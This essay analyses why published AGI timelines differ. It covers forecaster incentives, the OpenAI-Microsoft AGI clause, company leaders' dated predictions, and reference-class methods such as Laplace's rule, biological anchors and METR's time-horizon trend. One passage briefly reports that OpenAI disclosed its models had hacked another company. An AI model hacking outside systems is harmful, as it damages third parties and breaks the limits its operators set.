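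Laster and colleagues checked their model against twenty years of forecasts of American growth. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters differed widely from it year after year. Those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the average, and independent forecasters, who gain most from good publicity, were furthest from it. Laster and colleagues also cite a 1990 study by the economist Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts were biased towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether the bias was deliberate. His finding is the closest parallel in economics to a company leader forecasting AGI.

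Concern for reputation can instead pull forecasts towards the consensus, as *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains. Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2050 and a researcher's own evidence points to 2030. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is 2040. Readers who assume she is honest would infer from that forecast that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects AGI in 2040, so she will look best informed if they think her evidence pointed to 2040. She therefore publishes 2045, the midpoint between 2040 and the consensus.

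Readers who realise that forecasters slant their dates may stop taking precise dates at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become vague rather than slanted. They also find that a contest with one winner makes forecasters exaggerate their differences. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in a single model. An academic who wants her colleagues' respect and a public figure who wants headlines could therefore publish very different dates even if they expect the Singularity at the same time.

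### When a late warning costs more than an early one

A forecaster may also care more about errors in one direction. Suppose she publishes the date *d*. Each year by which it is too late costs *a*, because people prepare too slowly, and each year by which it is too early costs *b*, because they waste effort. Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that AGI arrives before *d*. Moving the date a little later adds to the cost at rate *a* if AGI has already arrived by then, and reduces it at rate *b* if not. She does best where the two balance:

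*a* × *F*(*d*) = *b* × (1 − *F*(*d*)), which gives *F*(*d*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a late warning is as bad as an early one, *F*(*d*) is one half and she publishes her median. If a late warning is three times as bad, *F*(*d*) is one quarter and she publishes her 25th percentile. On Metaculus's distribution for general AI, that date is March 2028, 32 months earlier than the crowd's median of November 2030, even though her beliefs match the crowd's.

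An official who thinks false alarms are three times as bad as late warnings would publish the 75th percentile, October 2036. Two people with the same beliefs about timing could therefore publish dates more than eight years apart.

Such a date is still biased, since it will usually be too early or usually be too late, but this bias is no evidence that the forecaster's beliefs are wrong. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) showed that standard tests of rationality have little power to distinguish an irrational forecaster from one for whom errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, even when the difference is slight.

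Someone who wants to sound an alarm loses nothing by publishing an early date, at least until that date passes. A trader who buys overpriced AGI contracts for the same reason can expect to lose money. This is an advantage of market prices over published dates, although the AGI market is so thin that moving the price would take little money.

### What company leaders have forecast

The table lists dated forecasts from four of the best-known AI company leaders: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

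| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Musk | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | Missed |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Period over, with no agreement that it happened |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days", possibly longer | Open |
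| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | No deadline given |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI during the current American presidential term | Open until January 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Due within months |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Nobel-level models in several fields in one to two years | Open until January 2028 |
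| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open until the end of 2027 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Open |
| August 2026 | Altman | A system he would call AGI before the end of 2026 | Due within weeks |

Musk has moved his predicted dates later as they approached. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people by about mid-2025. By January 2026, the latest date he gave was the end of 2027.

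Amodei's forecasts have also moved later, though by less. The middle of his range shifted from about the start to about the end of 2027 in fifteen months. Sarma and colleagues cite his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) for the 2026 date and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) for the estimate of one to two years. The June forecast comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) and depends on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power.

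A forecaster can keep predicting the same wait for AGI without being wrong. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every month, the expected wait would stay constant until it arrived. But Amodei argues that a steady trend is approaching a threshold, which implies that the wait should get shorter. Still, three loosely worded statements are too few to establish a pattern.

Altman's predicted dates have moved earlier. Exame's *5 vezes que Sam Altman chamou atenção* (2026) recalls his "few thousand days", which could mean 2030 or 2033 and is vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. In January 2025 he suggested AGI might arrive by the end of Donald Trump's term, according to Longterm Wiki. By August 2026 he expected OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year, he said in an interview for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026). In the same interview, OpenAI's head of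 research, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).

Altman may have had good reason to move his date. In October 2025 he set OpenAI the goal of building an AI as capable as a research intern by September 2026. Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), a Japanese news report, said in August that Astra was already at that level. But OpenAI decides what counts as an intern and Altman decides what he would consider AGI, so, like any forecasters who judge their own forecasts, they can make them come true by loosening the definitions.

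Altman had already lowered the bar for AGI in public. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, Heath reported, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He expected the world to carry on much as before, with superintelligence still a long way off. An earlier AGI date from Altman therefore doesn't necessarily mean an earlier Singularity date, even though he announced in July 2026 that the Singularity had begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) pointed out that he made that announcement days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company.

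### Money and inside knowledge

A company that is selling shares gains a lot from publishing an early date. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, profits that begin five years sooner are worth 61% more today. Early dates also help with recruitment, since many engineers want to be present when somebody builds AGI, and most receive part of their pay in shares.

The sums at stake grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic approached its offering at a valuation of $1.45 trillion, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. Anthropic has since gone public, and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.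 Going public also gives companies a reason to be cautious, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

However, company leaders see models that nobody outside their companies has used. 80,000 Hours gives this as the main reason not to dismiss their dates, and guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

If inside knowledge of new models explained the gap between leaders' and the public's forecasts, the public's forecasts should move towards the leaders' once those models are released. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus users' median date for general AI became about two years later, moving away from the leaders' dates, but between December 2025 and July 2026 it became two and a half years earlier, moving towards them. Inside knowledge may therefore explain some of the gap, but a head start of a few months on new models can hardly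 explain all of it.

Company spending looks like stronger evidence than speeches because being wrong costs money, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it is not independent evidence, since the firms that spend the most are often the ones that give the earliest dates. A company may also spend because it fears a rival will build AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is probably far away.

Some leaders believed in early AGI before they had anything to sell. In 2007, fourteen years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amodei told a friend that the Singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he still said so in 2023, long after Google had bought the company. It would be wrong to say that these men invented their beliefs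 to raise money. Incentives more plausibly explain part of the gap between Amodei's 2040 date and his current one, though AI has also improved enormously since 2007.

The rest could arise without dishonesty if a forecaster considers a late warning worse than an early one. The middle of Amodei's June range, about the end of 2027, is close to Metaculus's 25th percentile. Someone who shared the Metaculus crowd's beliefs but considered a late warning slightly more than three times as bad as an early one would publish roughly his date. Amodei wants governments to be able to block unsafe AI, so he has a reason to warn early as well as a reason to sell shares, and nobody can separate the effects of the two from the date alone.

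### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI had a direct financial interest in when AGI was declared. Its agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, required it to share revenue with Microsoft until it reached AGI, so an earlier declaration would have let OpenAI keep more of its revenue at Microsoft's expense.

However, the contract made it difficult for OpenAI to stop the payments by loosely declaring AGI. According to Tech Trenches, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts also had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

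On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the deal so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This removed OpenAI's financial reason to claim AGI, but also the risk that a casual claim would start a dispute with Microsoft. The old clause probably restrained OpenAI's language more than it encouraged early claims, because a claim could start a dispute long before it could bring in money.

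The timing fits this reading. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the amendment and said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Even Tech Trenches, which is openly hostile to Altman, concedes that a sequence of dates does not establish a motive.

OpenAI's charter creates a different incentive. In 2018 the company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If OpenAI's leaders took the promise literally, they would have a reason to give early dates for their own company and late ones for Anthropic.

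### Reasons to publish a later date

Company leaders sometimes gain by making AGI seem distant or unimportant, because a politician who hears that it will arrive next year and transform everything may want to regulate it at once. When Altman said AGI would "matter much less", he also claimed that many of the safety concerns do not arise at the moment AGI is reached, a view that suits the interests of a company about to build it.

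Researchers can also have a stake in later dates. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer. He has long argued that language models cannot reach it, and he designed an alternative approach that becomes more important if he is right. Critics see the same kind of interest in Altman and Amodei. This interest is no reason to think LeCun insincere, since people usually work on an approach because they believe in it.

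For most academics, embarrassment is the more likely pressure. Caviola and Saad (2025) report unusual evidence on this in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In early 2025, they asked 67 specialists how likely it was that somebody would create a digital mind (a computer with subjective experience) by 2040. Participants also guessed the median answer of the other specialists in their own group, and part of their pay depended on how accurately they guessed.

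| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers' answers by 18 points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that people may hold back early dates in professional settings, so everyone underestimates how common such forecasts are. This would strengthen the effect of reputation, because researchers would adjust their forecasts towards a consensus they think is more sceptical than it is.

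Another possible explanation is that the survey attracted people with early dates and the participants did not allow for this. The seven professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, which social pressure against early dates cannot explain. The question was also about consciousness, a more awkward subject for a scientist than AGI. The survey is a reason to suspect that experts play down early dates in public, but it provides little evidence of how many years this adds to published forecasts.

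### Campaign groups, enthusiasts and sceptics

Most campaign groups avoid giving dates, although they might seem the most likely to publish early ones, since people act more quickly when danger is near.

| Group or authors | Aim | Date | Direction the aim favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt to work on superintelligence | Declines to give one | Early |
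| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Cites the companies' goal of building it "in the coming decade" | Early |
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing work on the most powerful AI | No single date | Early |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, for 20 years in its 2024 plan | No single date | Early |
| 80,000 Hours | More people working on risks from AI | AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility" | Early |
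| AI Futures Project | Forecasts and scenarios that prepare people for AGI | About 2030, in its director's January 2026 estimate | Early |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wider enthusiasm for merging people with machines | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the Singularity | Early |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | Policies that treat AI like earlier technologies | None for AGI; decades for its economic effects | Late |

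Refusing to give a date is sensible for a campaigner. If the date passes and nothing happens, the cause is damaged, and a date only months away suggests that it is too late to act. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is much easier to foresee what superintelligence would do than when it will arrive. ControlAI's proposed ban makes sense only if there is a real chance of superintelligence within twenty years, but someone could believe that with a median arrival date of 2030 or 2070. Such groups have not published dates, so nobody can show that their forecasts are earlier or later than the market's.

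The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence takes its timeline, "the coming decade", from the AI companies' own goals. If those companies exaggerate to attract investors, the institute's campaign against them repeats the exaggeration, and a reader may wrongly count the companies and the institute as independent sources.

80,000 Hours comes closest to treating late warnings as more harmful than early ones. It compares AGI arriving soon to an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, and argues that nobody should wait for a consensus. Its summary table accordingly lists the year by which each group of forecasters gives AGI a 25% chance, which is the figure somebody would publish if late warnings were three times as harmful as early ones. For published AI researchers, that year is about 2032, while their median is 2047. The charity labels the column clearly, but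 a reader who remembers only the year will remember a date about fifteen years earlier than the median.

A campaigner's date can also differ from a market's because it assumes the campaign will fail. Suppose a group thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes. A trader might agree but see a 20% chance that governments will stop it first, and so price a $1 contract at 40 cents (0.8 × 50). Their forecasts differ by 10 points even though they agree about the technology. If the campaign succeeds, AGI will not arrive by 2030 and the group's warning will look like a false alarm.

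Company forecasts can instead help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A company leader who predicts AGI by 2027 attracts money and staff that may make it arrive sooner.

### Whether the belief or the mission came first

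If a group adopted its mission because of the dates it forecast, those dates are probably sincere. MIRI is an example. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about superhuman AI sooner. He later concluded that such an AI would probably be disastrous, and the institute turned to preventing the disaster. His belief that superhuman AI was possible and important did not change.

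At 80,000 Hours, too, the belief that AGI might come soon preceded the focus on it. The organization began in 2011 as a source of general career advice and decided to concentrate on AGI only in 2025, after forecasts of its arrival had moved much earlier.

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found organisations to deal with it, just as optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, so even founders' sincere forecasts will tend to be too early. Once an organisation has staff and donors, its founders also have a reason to resist evidence that the danger is distant.

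The same applies to people with the opposite view. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They had already published *AI Snake Oil*, so their readers expect scepticism from them, and admitting that AGI was close would be harder for them than for most academics. They also favour policies that make society more resilient over drastic restrictions on AI, and slow change makes those policies look more reasonable. But they were sceptical before they had an audience, and their argument is more about how technology spreads than about its invention, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI in 2030.

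Kurzweil's mission favours an early date, and for more than twenty years he has predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. Those dates made him an extreme optimist in 2005, but in 2026 his date for human-level AI is later than Altman's and only about a year earlier than the Metaculus median. If he had wanted to stay ahead of the field, he would have moved his date earlier. He may trust his trend line or be reluctant to change a date that made him famous.

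### How the AI 2027 dates moved

The AI Futures Project is the best case for testing whether a mission distorts dates, because it publishes numerical forecasts and revises them. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He was willing to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth to criticise the company freely, which is strong evidence against the idea that he adopted early dates for money. He had also published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI.

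In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. By the time the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was later, so both were later than the year in the title.

The title can differ from the medians without any intent to mislead. The forecasters described what they thought was the most likely single path, and the most likely year of a skewed distribution can come well before its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A group that wanted attention would naturally choose the earlier year for its title, and many readers remember only the title.

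The project then moved its dates later. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. In December 2025 the project published a new model of AI progress, and in January 2026 it explained how its forecasts had changed. The project's definition of AGI is also stricter than most. It requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is much harder than passing Metaculus's exam questions, although it does not require a robot.

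Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive in March 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23. A group that put alarm before accuracy would have had little reason to publish such a grade. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and a critic might have marked the vaguer ones more harshly.

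At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo, the best-known early forecaster, had a date about three years earlier than Metaculus's median for general AI, which was then 2033. By July that median had moved to November 2030, close to his January estimate. This makes it hard to attribute his date to advocacy without saying the same of the Metaculus crowd's, though it doesn't show that he is right.

### How independent the forecasters are

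The crowd may share some of the same influences. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters and AI laboratories share "social networks and incentives", which can lead both groups to make the same errors. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about.

The networks go back a long way. Amodei, who now heads a leading laboratory, read the small blog *Overcoming Bias* as a doctoral student, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Its main writers in those years were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest campaign against superintelligence. Hanson is an economist who did much to develop prediction markets, which might serve as a neutral check on both the laboratories and the campaigners.

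Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded several organisations that forecast or write about AI, including AI Impacts, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, 80,000 Hours and MIRI. It also commissioned an influential model that estimates when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that he or the foundation asked for particular dates, and these organisations disagree by decades. But a foundation concerned about AI is more likely to fund research by people who find the issue urgent.

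Undisclosed ties are a more serious problem. Epoch AI, a research group that also forecasts AI progress, created the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks like this one, so a company that influences a benchmark can indirectly influence the dates they publish.

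RAND's review has some ties to the companies it covers. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, and Kokotajlo and Narayanan gave feedback on it. Its human authors checked the text and found no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, though they acknowledge the models might share blind spots.

Traders can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who owns shares in an AI company could buy AGI contracts to make the technology look closer. Sarma and colleagues raise this possibility but don't cite a case.

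Forecasting firms have their own products to defend. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for its median expert and 2033 for its median member of the public. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to describing them as "bullish". It pointed out that the human score dates from 2024, that many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and that repeated attempts by many AI systems make it more likely that one will beat the score by luck.

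These objections are reasonable, and Good Judgment took several of them from the superforecasters' own comments. They also protect Good Judgment's business, while FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasters, gains if people believe the opposite. The superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups for a machine to beat their score, although some of them earn money from forecasts that such a machine could replace.

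## How the choice of historical comparison moves the date

Two forecasters can agree on what AGI means, read the same news, have nothing to gain from an early or late date, and still differ by decades because they chose different reference classes, the sets of past cases they consider comparable. One may treat AGI as a goal that researchers have missed every year since the 1950s, while the other treats it as the next point on a curve that has climbed steeply since 2020.

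### When to start counting

The simplest calculation uses only how long people have tried and failed to build AGI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, the calculation assumes that researchers have the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding each year, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible when they began.

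For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of *n* + *N* failures in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *N* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *N* more failures follow the first *n*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1). The chance of success within the next *N* years is therefore

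1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1) = *N*/(*n* + *N* + 1).

This reaches one half when *N* = *n* + 1, so the median wait is always a year longer than the time already spent.

Most histories of AI begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Someone could also start counting in 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The table gives the results at the end of 2026.

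| Count starts | Years without AGI | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 5% | 12% | 2097 |
| 2012 | 14 | 21% | 40% | 2041 |
| 2020 | 6 | 36% | 59% | 2033 |

Changing only the start date moves the median by 64 years. Counting from 2012 gives almost the same date as AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, and counting from 2020 gives a date within three years of the Metaculus forecast, though there is no sign that either group calculated its date this way.

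The rule also ignores progress in AI, because the only evidence it uses is that AGI has not arrived. Each year without AGI adds one year to the time spent and another to the wait, so the median moves two years later. Counting from 1956, the median was 2085 at the end of 2020. Six years later it is 2097, even though AI has improved rapidly in that time.

### Semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson worked through this calculation in a report for Open Philanthropy and rejected it. If every value of *p* is equally plausible, its average value is 50%, so someone at the Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 98% chance by 2020. Hardly anyone would accept those odds for any other ambitious technology.

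Davidson's alternative, which he called a semi-informative prior, starts from a much lower chance of success in the first year. To choose it, he considered other technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and other developments that transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as a central figure. If the first-year chance is 1/*X*, his preferred version of the formula becomes

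*N*/(*n* + *N* + *X* − 1),

and Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With *X* at 300, the chance was 4%. At the end of 2026, the same formula gives a median date of 2395.

Davidson also counted attempts by growth in the total work done by AI researchers and by growth in the computing power used to develop AI, rather than by calendar year. Both were growing fast, so these methods counted far more attempts before 2036. The first raised the central estimate for 2036 to 8%, and the second raised it to 15%. His weighted average over the different versions gave an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036, and at most 35% by 2100.

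These figures estimate what somebody should believe who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. They are not Davidson's forecast, because he meant them to be updated with other evidence, and a great deal has appeared since 2021. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. To get from 8% to 75%, a forecaster needs evidence about 35 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Metaculus's easier definition could account for some of the difference, but what people have seen AI do since 2021 has to account for much of the rest.

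### Comparing computers with brains

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Biological Anchors*, is the brain-based model that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, used that to estimate how much computation developers would need to train a transformative AI system, and projected when someone could afford that much. Her median forecast was about 2050, according to Sarma and colleagues.

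Kurzweil also compares computers with the brain, but his date of 2029 is two decades earlier than Cotra's. He asks when a machine will match the brain's speed, whereas Cotra asked when developers could afford to train such a machine, which takes vastly more computation.

Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, but how far an error shifts the forecast date depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose the true requirement is 100 times the estimate. If the computing power that developers can afford doubles every two and a half years, AGI arrives about 17 years later than forecast. If it grows fivefold a year, the delay is under three years. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, although part of that growth came from bigger budgets, which cannot keep growing so fast indefinitely.

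Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that put newer data into models of this kind and got about 2030. Computing and algorithms had both improved faster than she had assumed. The date moved by twenty years while the brain comparison stayed the same, which is a reason not to rely on any single output of the model. Nor has anyone shown that a system trained with that much computation would have general intelligence.

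### Electricity and economic growth

People who expect slow change often compare AI with electricity. American factories began to adopt electric power long before it made manufacturing as a whole more productive, and Sarma and colleagues put the lag at two to four decades. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the Metaculus median forecast, the same lag would put the economic transformation between about 2050 and 2070.

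The comparison gives no date for AGI itself, and the lag may be shorter this time. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI could also help companies install it.

Long-run economic growth can support a much earlier date. For most of history, the world economy grew faster as it got bigger, since more people had more ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Some forecasters treat the date at which the curve becomes infinite as a rough date for a Singularity, although nothing real becomes infinite. David Roodman, also writing for Open Philanthropy, fitted such a curve to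 estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and in 2020 reported a median date of 2047.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to the human population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, which has just passed. The actual population that day was a little over 8 billion. Birth rates began to fall within a decade of the paper, and the growth rate fell with them.

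A forecaster who looks only at the United States since 1900 sees income per person growing at a fairly steady 2% a year, with no sign of a Singularity. As with Laplace's rule, the result depends heavily on when the data begin.

### Extending METR's trend

The comparison that dominates current arguments covers only seven years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

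*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

To turn this into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how long a task an AGI should be able to complete. The table starts from a task length of 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026.

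| Length of task required | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | December 2029 | July 2032 |

All of these dates are earlier than any in the Laplace table. Because growth is exponential, the choice of threshold matters little. A career is 480 times as long as a month, but using a career as the threshold instead of a month makes the date less than five years later.

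It may matter even less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that there are many true year-long tasks. She points out that people split big software projects into pieces lasting a few weeks. If AI agents could do the same perfectly, a system that handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

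She follows the trend closely, yet she had to raise her own forecast sharply within months. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100. The measurements are also very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest pace.

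The more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, a computer can score them, and the human times are for people new to the project. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The best recent attempts were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had been clearly below it.

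Data from inside AI companies point the same way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's trend give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold error is only five doublings, so it would delay the dates in the table by 18 months at the faster pace and 2.7 years at the slower one. However, Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the delay would keep growing.

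OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports Naam more clearly on the size of the gap than on its growth. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. That is roughly METR's long-run pace or faster. Naam's figures use a stricter 80% standard, and progress towards reliable work may well be slower.

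### Which groups use which comparison

Different groups favour different historical comparisons. The AI Futures Project, which based part of *AI 2027* on METR's trend, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their scores on it, that METR shares a building in Berkeley with several AI safety groups, and that the AI Futures Project works one floor above. Amodei bases his forecasts on scaling laws and on AI that helps to build its successors. Economists and critics of early dates, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, are more likely to favour the comparison with electricity.

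The same result can also prompt different comparisons. After METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, the safety-minded blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano looked at inputs instead and found that faster growth in spending and other resources appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the pace depends on budgets that may not keep growing as quickly.

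But the choice of comparison isn't closely tied to the forecaster's group. Davidson, Cotra and Roodman all wrote for Open Philanthropy and published within about a year. Davidson's calculation gave a median after 2100, Cotra's gave 2050 and Roodman's gave 2047. If the comparison had been chosen to serve the foundation's mission, the foundation probably would not have published Davidson's 8%. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

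The best data on this come from the Forecasting Research Institute's ratings of AI's importance in 2040, because the scale compares AI with past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity and 24% that it would rank with agriculture. Superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. Among experts who answered twice, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity rose from 38% to 53% in nine months, while the most common choice among superforecasters rose from credit cards to electricity. The question was about importance rather than dates, so the two groups might still reason differently about when AGI will arrive.

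### Evidence or convenience

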